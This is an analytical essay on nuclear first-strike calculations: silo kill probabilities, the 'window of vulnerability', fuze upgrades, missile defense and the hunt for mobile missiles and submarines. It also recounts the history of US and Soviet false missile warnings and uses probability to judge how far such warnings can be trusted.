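An attacker has to plan for the worst plausible result as well as the average one. Bunn and Tsipis made this point in 1983, when many Americans feared that 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly all of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. They started with a simple calculation of such an attack and added complications one at a time.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Silos destroyed |
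|---|---|
| Two perfectly reliable warheads per silo | 86 percent |
| Reliability of 75 percent | 72 percent |
| Mild interference between warheads | 65 percent |
| Accuracy, reliability and yield somewhat worse than expected, and silos harder | 45 percent |
| A shared aiming error of about 280 meters | 31 percent |

Warheads aimed at the same silo can interfere with each other, an effect called fratricide. William Odom warned about it in 1979. If two warheads reach a silo together, radiation from the first explosion can disable the second warhead. If the second arrives a few seconds later, it meets a fireball, winds strong enough to hold up a two-ton boulder, and thousands of tons of rising debris. The warhead is traveling at about six kilometers per second, so a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. Dust would wear away its nose cone and throw it off course.

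Large dust particles may take 20 minutes to fall. An attacker who waits for them to settle before sending a second wave gives the defender time to launch, because a missile climbing slowly out of its silo can pass through dust that would ruin an incoming warhead. In the Soviet example, a quarter of the first wave would have failed, leaving at least a quarter of the Minutemen undamaged and ready to fire. If those missiles were launched before the second wave arrived, the attack would have destroyed 56 percent of the force. The attacker could try to pin them down with further explosions overhead, but this would use still more warheads.

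Nobody has tested fratricide, so the size of its effect is a guess. Engineers estimate silo hardness from scale models and chemical explosives because nobody has exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion.

Warheads can also share an aiming error, or bias. Random misses average out over 2,000 warheads, but an error in the map of a missile field, or in the model of gravity along the route, shifts every warhead the same way. Flight tests may not reveal it. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometers, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Bunn and Tsipis found that a bias under 100 meters hardly mattered for large Soviet warheads. Smaller modern warheads have less room for error, since a 90-kiloton warhead has to land within about 160 meters of a 2,000-psi silo to destroy it.

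Timing also makes a first strike harder, because a missile's flight time depends on its base and the silo field it targets. If the attacker launches all its missiles at once, some fields are hit before others. If it staggers the launches so that the warheads land together, the earliest launches give the defender extra warning.

In 1983, the Soviet Union would have had difficulty timing an attack to destroy both American bombers on the ground and Minuteman missiles in their silos. Only missiles fired from submarines could reach the bombers before they took off, and these were too inaccurate to destroy silos. If the Soviet Union had launched its submarine missiles and ICBMs together, warheads would have exploded on the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before others reached the silos. A president waiting for proof of an attack would have had it while the Minuteman missiles could still be launched.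 If the Soviet Union had delayed the submarine launches so that all the warheads landed together, the bombers would have had time to escape.

This protection is weaker today. American bombers no longer stand armed on alert, so warning would save fewer of them, and a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy silos could attack silos and bomber bases at the same time. Bunn and Tsipis expected such missiles, and calculated that a Soviet force twice as accurate could destroy more than 80 percent of the Minutemen, even with some fratricide and bad luck. A weapon much more accurate than it needs to be can destroy a silo despite small errors.

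### The window of vulnerability

Bunn and Tsipis were responding to fears of a "window of vulnerability," a predicted period from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade, during which Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most American silos. According to a common estimate, the Soviet Union would need only 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs to destroy about 90 percent of the American force.

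Paul Nitze gave the idea its most influential form. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, breaks the argument into steps. The Soviet attack would succeed using only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. The president would then hesitate to strike back, because the Soviet Union could respond by destroying American cities. Since both sides could foresee this, Moscow could win a crisis without firing anything. Opponents such as Richard Garwin and McGeorge Bundy doubted that the attack would work and thought no Soviet leader could count on the United States not to retaliate.

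Nitze's argument relied on an estimate of Soviet accuracy. When the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1974, US intelligence put their CEP at about 470 meters. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B argued that this figure understated Soviet accuracy, and later estimates used about 400 meters. After new Soviet flight tests in 1977, American analysts put the CEP of the improved missiles at 220 to 280 meters. By 1981 US intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos, and that this share would rise to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

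Soviet test records later showed that the improved missiles had a CEP of about 350 to 430 meters. Podvig found the figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official who dealt with the defense industry. Because the formula squares the CEP, an increase from 250 to 400 meters lowers the 550-kiloton warhead's chance of destroying a silo in the earlier example from 63 percent to 33 percent. Two such warheads per silo, each 75 percent reliable, would destroy only about 43 percent of the silos, before any allowance for fratricide.

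The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 meters until 1988. Podvig calculates that in 1991 it barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier. Von Hippel, drawing on the same work, concludes that it never did. By either account, the "window of vulnerability" was not open when American leaders built the MX and Trident II missiles to close it.

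The argument had lost some of its official support by then. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that the United States could tolerate vulnerability in one part of its force as long as the other parts were not vulnerable. The commission did not need to know the true accuracy of Soviet missiles to reach that conclusion, so it is more reliable than either side's calculations.

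American analysts had assumed the worst wherever they were uncertain. Russian and Chinese analysts have the same incentive today. According to Snyder, Russian experts told a senior American diplomat in about 2000 that US nuclear and precision conventional weapons could destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic arsenal. The estimate may have been too high, but it could still have influenced how quickly Russia planned to launch.

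### A fuze that corrects for misses

Russian silos are now much easier to destroy than American ones were in the 1970s. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a US submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent.

Part of the improvement comes from a new fuze, the device that controls when a warhead explodes. The Navy began receiving it in 2009 on the W76-1, its most numerous warhead. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) explains that an explosion in the air can destroy a silo if it happens inside a dome-shaped space above the silo. The older fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far passed through the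 dome and exploded beyond it.

The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometers up, above most of the atmosphere. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will overshoot, so the fuze adjusts the height of the explosion to keep it inside the dome. Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo so that warheads falling short still come close enough. More warheads therefore explode close enough to destroy the silo, even though the missile is no more accurate than before.

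Kristensen and colleagues give the warhead a 99 percent chance of destroying a target built to withstand 2,000 psi and an 86 percent chance at 10,000 psi, the hardness they say the US military assumes for some Russian silos. Snyder uses the standard formula, adjusted for the smaller yield, and gets 84 percent at 2,000 psi and 89 percent at 1,500 psi, which he considers the likely maximum hardness in Russia and China.

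These disagreements have little effect on the result. If the United States aimed two independent warheads, each 85 percent reliable, at each of Russia's 126 occupied silos, three to nine missiles would survive under all of these estimates except Snyder's least favorable, which would leave ten. The attack would use 252 warheads, about a quarter of those the United States deploys on submarines. Fratricide or a shared aiming error could save more silos, but a Russian planner could hardly rely on either.

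The US government denies that the refurbished warhead has new military capabilities. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) contrasts this with a Pentagon budget document that credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability." Britain, which uses the same fuzing system, said the destructive power of its warhead had not changed. Even if the explosion is no more powerful, the chance of destroying a silo can rise sharply.

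China's new silos would also be individually vulnerable, but attacking all 343 with two warheads each would take 686 American warheads, about 40 percent of those deployed. Snyder's figure for a 1,500-psi silo, again with 85 percent reliability, implies that about 20 silos would survive. If only 100 silos held missiles, about six of those would survive. But an attacker who did not know which silos held missiles would have to hit them all, including the empty ones.

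### Conventional missiles against silos

A very accurate conventional missile may be able to destroy a silo despite having a smaller blast than a nuclear weapon. Snyder modeled two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the smaller JASSM, that would bury themselves beside a silo before exploding. He calculated the greatest distance at which the shaking would be as damaging as the weakest nuclear ground shock that would destroy the silo. By his estimate, a Tomahawk would have to explode within about nine meters of the center of a Russian or Chinese silo.

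If a Tomahawk can destroy a 1,500-psi silo by landing within nine meters of it, a circular error probable (CEP) of three meters gives it a 99.8 percent chance of success. The CEP is the radius within which half the missiles land, and three meters is the limit the US government gives for its precision weapons. The JASSM's chance with the same CEP is 92 percent. Against a harder American silo, missiles similar to the Tomahawk and the JASSM would have chances of about 98 and 74 percent, respectively. With less favorable assumptions, including a CEP of four meters, the JASSM-like missile's chance falls to 35 percent.

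The model compares ground motions because details of how silos cushion their missiles are secret. Snyder wants more detailed engineering calculations to check the model. Defenders might use cages, wires or other obstacles to slow an incoming missile before it could burrow into the ground. They might also shoot some missiles down or jam satellite navigation, although both types of missile have other means of guidance.

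Another obstacle is that these missiles fly slower than sound, so one fired from 1,000 kilometers away takes nearly an hour or more to arrive. If Russia detected an attack on its silos, it would have time to launch. Snyder points out that cruise missiles may escape detection, especially in a large conventional war in which hundreds of others are already flying toward ordinary targets. A gradual loss of silos during a war is therefore more plausible than a sudden disarming attack. Russian leaders might then have to decide whether a conventional campaign was turning into an attempt to disarm them.

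### Missile defense after a first strike

A missile defense that could do little against a whole arsenal might still stop many of the warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose a defense can engage 50 warheads and stops three out of four. If 800 warheads arrive, about 762 get through, but if only 20 arrive, five get through. Anyone judging whether a first strike could succeed therefore has to consider the attack and the attacker's missile defense together.

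Russian and Chinese planners worry about this combination. In 2017 Kristensen and colleagues projected that the United States could have 500 to 700 of its newest ship-based SM-3 interceptors by the 2030s. A cautious Russian planner may assume that these would work against ICBM warheads accompanied by decoys, though how many actually would is a separate question.

Golden Dome, the nationwide missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, would add interceptors in orbit, meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning and before the warheads and decoys separate. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and most of the interceptors would be over other parts of the world at any given moment, so a country could strain the defense by launching many missiles at once from one area. Missiles that survived a first strike would probably strain it less, because there would be fewer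 of them and they might launch at different times. Even an imperfect shield could therefore increase the pressure on an opponent to launch its missiles together before an attack reached them.

Russia and China can also respond to American missile defense by building more warheads, adding decoys, attacking satellites or using weapons that fly around it. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. Cheng lists American missile defense among the likely reasons for the increase, along with Taiwan and Xi Jinping's wider ambitions. Before most of this growth, Milne (2017) calculated in *Hope Springs Eternal* that the United States and China could still do each other extraordinary damage, although some outcomes might favor the United States. A larger Chinese force makes those outcomes less likely if enough of it survives.

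### Finding mobile missiles

During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made mobile missiles much easier to find.

The time between the last sighting and the explosion matters more than the quality of the satellite image. As a rough illustration, if a warhead arrives half an hour after the last sighting, a truck driving at 40 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometers. If a blast of 5 psi would wreck the truck, a 300-kiloton warhead covers about 25 square kilometers, so the attacker would need about 50 warheads to be sure of destroying it. With a delay of 15 minutes, the attacker would need about 13. If sensors could track the truck continuously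 and correct the warhead's aim in flight, one might be enough.

In practice, missile trucks keep mostly to roads, which helps an attacker, but trees, tunnels, bad weather and decoys make them harder to find. Kristensen and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which 125 Minuteman warheads set fire to some 8,000 square miles of the forests where Russian launchers might hide. The attacker would not need to know the launchers' exact locations, but could not be sure of destroying them all before any fired.

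Russia has 198 road-mobile ICBMs. If a fifth were away from their garrisons, as in the late Soviet period, about 40 would have a good chance of surviving a surprise attack. In a crisis, Russia could disperse many more. China has 132 road-mobile launchers, but it stores most of its warheads separately, so an attack on the storage sites might leave the launchers without warheads.

### Whether submarines can still hide

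The United States can wait before retaliating mainly because its submarines are hard to find. A technology that exposed them would therefore weaken the case for waiting more than any improvement in the ability to destroy silos. Lieber and Press think this is possible. They point out that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War, and they expect AI and better sensors to make submarines even harder to hide.

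AI could help find submarines by picking a faint, repeated pattern out of years of ocean noise, or by combining signals that analysts now examine separately, but only if those signals reach a sensor. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so satellites and aircraft cannot see a deep submarine directly. Sound travels much farther, but submarine builders have spent decades reducing noise, and currents and temperature layers bend what remains. Magnetic disturbances and wakes fade with distance or get lost among natural ones.

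A navy searching the ocean for submarines with short-range sensors would need a great many of them. If a submarine could be anywhere in ten million square kilometers and each sensor could hear it from ten kilometers away, covering the area would take about 32,000 sensors. If each sensor gave one false alarm a month, the navy would have to sort out more than 1,000 a day. AI might do the sorting, but the navy would still have to place the sensors, power them, collect their data and keep the opposing navy from removing them.

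In a first strike on the United States, the attacker would have to locate all eight to ten submarines at sea at the same time and have a weapon close enough to sink each before it could fire. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of sinking each of eight submarines, and each hunt were independent of the others, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one survived, carrying about 90 warheads. The United States might also detect the attempt early, since eight hunting groups closing on eight submarines would be hard to hide.

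Smaller submarine fleets have less protection. Britain normally has one submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only one. China has six submarines in total and Russia has 13. In 2017, when two or three of Russia's were usually in overhaul, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that it could realistically get 400 to 500 submarine warheads to sea. That would be more than enough for retaliation, but only if Russia sent the submarines out before an attack and could keep American submarines from following them. The Cold War record gives Moscow and Beijing good reason to worry about being followed, while no comparable tracking of American submarines is publicly known.

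### Evidence that would settle it

Full-range missile test results, including any shared aiming errors, and reliable figures for silo hardness would be the most useful evidence of how many silos would survive, but governments keep both secret. This evidence would probably change the policy debate very little, because under all current estimates two accurate warheads per silo would destroy most silos, and American retaliation does not depend on the missiles in the surviving silos.

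The survival of mobile missiles and submarines depends mainly on how many an enemy could locate at the same moment, and for how long. Occasional discoveries reveal little about this. Armed forces could measure it by hunting their own launchers and submarines in unannounced exercises and recording how often they could have struck all of them within an hour. A missile defense would need a similar test, against many missiles and realistic decoys launched without advance notice to its operators.

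Outsiders will probably never see the results, but they can watch what governments do. If the US Navy began moving its patrols closer to home, surrounding its submarines with escorts or asking for another way to base its warheads, that would suggest it no longer believed its submarines could stay hidden at sea. For Russia and China, the best evidence would be how many armed submarines and mobile missiles they keep away from base on an ordinary day.

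## How far a warning of attack can be trusted

Launching before impact saves vulnerable missiles only if the attack is real. If the warning is false, the launch starts a nuclear war. The case for launching early therefore depends on how often warning systems give false alarms and how reliably officers can recognize them within a few minutes. The American and Soviet systems both produced false alarms during the Cold War, and none led to a launch. Supporters and critics of launch on warning draw opposite conclusions from this record.

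### How common false alarms are

In 1969, Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, supplied figures for the Nixon White House's case against firing on warning. He wrote in a briefing paper, which the National Security Archive later published, that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radars were false. (These radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches beyond the curve of the earth.) Lynn expected a new warning satellite to do far better, with perhaps one false alarm a year. Even at that rate, which would be excellent for a sensor, somebody would have to spot 50 false alarms in time over 50 years.

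Officers dismiss most false reports at a low level. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the fullest public count. The two senators investigated a series of alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. At the time, officers at the main US command posts discussed unusual readings in conference calls, and more senior people joined as the threat seemed more serious.

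| Type of call | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Explain a sensor reading or an adjustment to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | Evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Bring in senior officers and begin protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | Bring in the president | None, then or earlier |

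There was one threat assessment conference for about every 37 possible threats. If one in 37 of those conferences had gone on to the last stage, a president would have received a false report of an attack about every 14 years. The real rate should be lower, because the evidence usually becomes clearer as a call goes on, but 18 months of data is too little to show by how much. The count is also incomplete, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by faulty computers and communications equipment, which its spokesmen thought occurred two or three times a year.

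Sensor readings led to two of the four threat assessment conferences. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom joined the conference call at four in the morning. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), his memorandum to Brzezinski, describes how "chilling" it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that were left. Under the rules, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call, but he held back because no second radar had confirmed the track.

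Hart and Goldwater attributed the report to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) had already written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation made a falling object look less likely, and that the radar's software should have recognized one anyway. The public documents leave the cause uncertain.

In the other case, in March 1980, the missiles were real. Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands area as part of their training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

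### The moon, a test scenario and a faulty chip

On October 5, 1960, less than a week after it began operating, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the moon coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals reaching NORAD indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Some accounts describe officers calmly checking the system, while others describe a sense of panic. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that the officers quickly understood the report to be false, but not how long this took. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day, which made an attack on the United States even less plausible.

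A radar measures an object's distance by timing its echo. An echo from a missile 3,000 kilometers away takes about a fiftieth of a second to return, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. Engineers solved the problem within weeks. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, they made the equipment reject echoes with the moon's delay. The correction was simple, but Wright points out that nobody had thought of the problem while designing the system.

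On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens, and the system automatically sent it to other command posts. The popular explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software, which was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

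NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Harold Brown's secret report to President Carter contradicts this. In the version that Odom forwarded with a cover note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear forces had received orders to increase their alert. Brown had reason to play down the incident, but he told Carter plainly about bomber alerts the following June, so he probably would have mentioned one here.

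Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data without relying on NORAD's computers. Within a minute, their officers saw that this data did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. The radars had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no matching launches. Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Either is fast for an investigation, but in Blair's timeline the president's briefing begins nine minutes after launch.

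Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained privately to Carter that there "should be no errors in such matters." Pentagon officials drafted a dismissive reply. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser (1979), wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The next failure came from a test message that NORAD continuously sent to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On May 28, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while a screen at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone took alert measures.

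False missile warnings appeared again on June 3, 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the command's duty controller had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, describes what happened next. Strategic Air Command's screen began to show 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's showed 200 missiles and later 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference call about the warning ended 32 minutes after the first false number appeared, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

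Officers soon suspected an error because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different counts. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack. On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning within about four minutes, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

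One story about Brzezinski could be about either alarm. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary who had worked for Brzezinski, wrote in his memoirs that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive connects the story with November 1979, and Gates's mention of an exercise tape supports that date, but the hour and the numbers are closer to those of June 3. The story is secondhand and its details are uncertain, but it suggests that an experienced official could believe a false warning even without a major crisis to make it plausible.

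### The Soviet and Russian alarms

Almost no documents about Soviet false alarms are public, but Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting Communist Party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The command center of the early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither error activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

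The most famous Soviet false alarm came on the night of September 26, 1983, at the command center for the warning satellites, south of Moscow. A computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack." Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators also checked the satellite image and saw no missiles. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A military commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

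According to Podvig, the computer sent the alarm automatically to the command center of the early-warning army, and it apparently went all the way to the General Staff, so Petrov did not save the world by withholding the warning, as is popularly believed. He contributed the assessment that followed it. His judgment was sound and useful, but avoiding a nuclear war did not depend on it alone. Podvig thinks that officers higher up would probably have recognized the error anyway, since alarms reached them fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that they were considering a response. Even if they had believed the warning, it could at most have led to the preliminary command.

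On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, within view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. By all indications, it set off an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

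The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk with military leaders during the incident. Many accounts treat this as the closest Russia has come to a nuclear launch, but Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase then. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were activated, and there is some evidence that officials first showed Yeltsin how his terminal worked the following day. Even if it was activated during the flight, the leaders could have sent only the preliminary command without confirmation of an attack, and there is no account of them sending it. With so much in dispute, it is uncertain how long the alarm lasted or who believed it.

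Several of these alarms involved new equipment. The Greenland radar had been operating for only days, NORAD's computer system had come into use in 1979, and the Soviet military had formally accepted its warning satellites only nine months before Petrov's alarm. In 2015, before China had its present satellites, Wright predicted that China would find bugs as it built a warning system. If China now prepares to launch on warning, it will depend on sensors and software whose faults it has had little time to find.

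### Shared computers and shared data

The McDonnell Douglas analysts thought matching false alarms almost impossible, and they may have been right about the sensors. In none of the major alarms described here did satellites and radars both detect the same nonexistent attack. But their calculation left out the equipment between the sensors and the people. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked normally, and the false warnings came from a computer system that combined or transmitted their data.

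A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. The US warning system was exposed to this risk in 1980. Satellite data and reports from the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles went directly to all four main command posts, but data from the other radars, including those that would detect ICBMs, went only to NORAD, which analyzed them and sent out the results. If NORAD's computers had corrupted those results, the Pentagon could have checked them only against satellite data, not against the original radar data.

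Test data are especially dangerous because engineers design them to resemble a real attack. A good simulation would show missiles of the right types, launched in a sensible order toward likely targets, whereas the random 2s looked wrong almost at once. If such test data entered the system early enough, they could make the satellite and radar displays show the same false attack, which the direct connections prevented in November 1979.

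Communication lines that are meant to be independent can also fail together. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes how Strategic Air Command lost its telephone and telegraph lines to NORAD in the early 1960s. Because the lines were supposed to be independent, losing them all at once looked like the start of an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. But every line ran through the same relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A B-52 flying near Thule radioed the radar station there and confirmed that nothing had happened.

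Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor, does not prevent a false alarm if satellites and radars both correctly detect a research rocket or a test missile and officers mistake it for an attack.

### The same warning in calm and in crisis

How much to believe a warning depends on how often the system is wrong and also on how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, combines the two. Let A be the chance of an attack on a given day, and F the chance that a convincing false alarm occurs on a day without one. If a real attack would always produce a warning, then:

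Chance that a warning is real = A ÷ [A + (1 − A) × F]

Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack is one in a million and the chance of a convincing false alarm is one in 10,000, or about one every 27 years. Over a million such days there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms, so only one warning in 101 would be real. Now suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks and about one false alarm, so nearly every warning would be real.

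| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that the warning is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 99 percent |

The sensors are equally good in every row. An officer who dismisses a warning in peacetime and one who believes an identical warning during a war scare could both be reasoning correctly.

Nobody can measure the chance of an attack. Suppose a president thinks it is one in 100 before a warning arrives, when it is really one in 100,000. The president will then be 99 percent sure that the warning is real, but the true chance is only about 9 percent. Fear of the enemy can therefore make a doubtful warning seem almost certain. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because forces are moving, crews are tired and both sides may be testing missiles or interfering with each other's sensors. If a convincing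 false alarm became ten times as likely, the 99 percent in the last row would fall to 91.

A second type of sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent. Suppose officers believe a warning only when a second sensor confirms it, and that sensor wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Even on a calm day, a confirmed warning would then be about 99 percent likely to be real. If a shared fault made the second sensor confirm one false alarm in 100, the figure would be only 50 percent. Confidence in a confirmed warning depends heavily on the rate of these common-cause failures, which neither the contractor's analysts nor anyone since has been able to measure well.

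Even a 99 percent chance that an attack is real may not justify launching. If a president judges that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a real attack, launching early would make sense only when the warning was more than 99.9 percent likely to be true. The ratio is a matter of judgment, but it should be higher for a country whose submarines could retaliate later than for one with few survivable weapons.

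### Why officers disbelieved the alarms

Officers made a rough version of this calculation in their heads. Petrov did not expect a surprise attack, despite the tension between Moscow and Washington that autumn. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than a few missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable.

American officers used similar clues. In June 1978, a radar in North Dakota, one of the last links in the warning sequence, reported a threat. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that the radar's place in that sequence had made an attack seem very unlikely from the start, presumably because other sensors should have detected the missiles first. NORAD found a computer error, and the call ended after seven minutes.

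Podvig says the poor reputation of Soviet equipment helped keep the country safe. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognized the order as a mistake, but one division-level center obeyed it.

These habits offer less protection in a crisis. Petrov's first reason would disappear if war already seemed likely, and his second if the false attack were large, like the one in November 1979. His third weakens as engineers remove faults, because people learn to trust equipment that is usually right. Better sensors reduce the number of false alarms, which may well outweigh the danger of greater trust, but officers will have less practice in doubting the alarms that remain.

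During the Cuban missile crisis there were several false warnings, some involving NORAD, and no one launched missiles in response. These cases show that people can stay skeptical under severe pressure, but there are too few of them to show how often people would. Both sides could also launch fewer missiles on warning in 1962 than they could 20 years later, which makes it harder to generalize from the crisis.

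Doubting a warning is dangerous if the attack is real. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored." Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers could have handled a real attack that began with a stream of erroneous data. An enemy might also create false alarms on purpose, to teach officers to ignore the warning system or to confuse them while missiles were on the way. A state that plans to launch before impact has to guard against both acting on a false alarm and dismissing a real one, and making officers more skeptical reduces the first risk but increases the second. A missed warning does much less harm if the state can wait for explosions before it retaliates.

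### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had judged the machines' false data correctly and taken only reversible precautions. After the November alarm, Brown similarly told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way." In a 1980 memorandum quoted by Time, he went further, saying there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer information.

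The details of the incidents give this view considerable support. Officers usually had several reasons to reject an alarm, not just one person's hunch. The American system never reached the stage at which the president would have joined the call. Soviet leaders also planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, which Podvig considers perhaps the most important protection of all. But that protection came from not launching on warning, so the Soviet record offers little reassurance to a country that intends to launch on warning.

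The United States also learned from its mistakes. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that NORAD had built a separate facility for testing software. NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its own officers a display of what they were sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not set off alert measures, as one would expect if the changes had worked.

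Critics think success depended too much on circumstances. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator for problems in the design of the whole command system. He points out that a false alarm might have escalated much further if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches that caused a threat assessment conference in March 1980 came only 11 weeks before the chip failure. If both had happened on the same night, the displays would have shown 200 missiles while the sensors were detecting four real ones.

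The response in June was also slower and less sensible than the official account suggests. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) compares the surviving timelines. In one, NORAD reported within three minutes of the first false number that no sensor had detected an attack. Yet 21 minutes later the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation much too generous, because the upgrade itself sent a command aircraft into the air. He concludes that "it is too easy for the checklist to prevail" over an officer's judgment, even when the right information is on the screen.

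No record could prove Brown's claim of "no chance". He was less confident in his June report to Carter, where he called the situation very serious and said the failures had weakened his trust in the computers. The critics sometimes treat every false alarm as a narrow escape, although most ended several steps short of a launch decision. The known incidents suggest that the safeguards worked well against isolated errors in fairly calm periods. They provide little evidence about how the safeguards would handle several errors at once, or a convincing error during a war.

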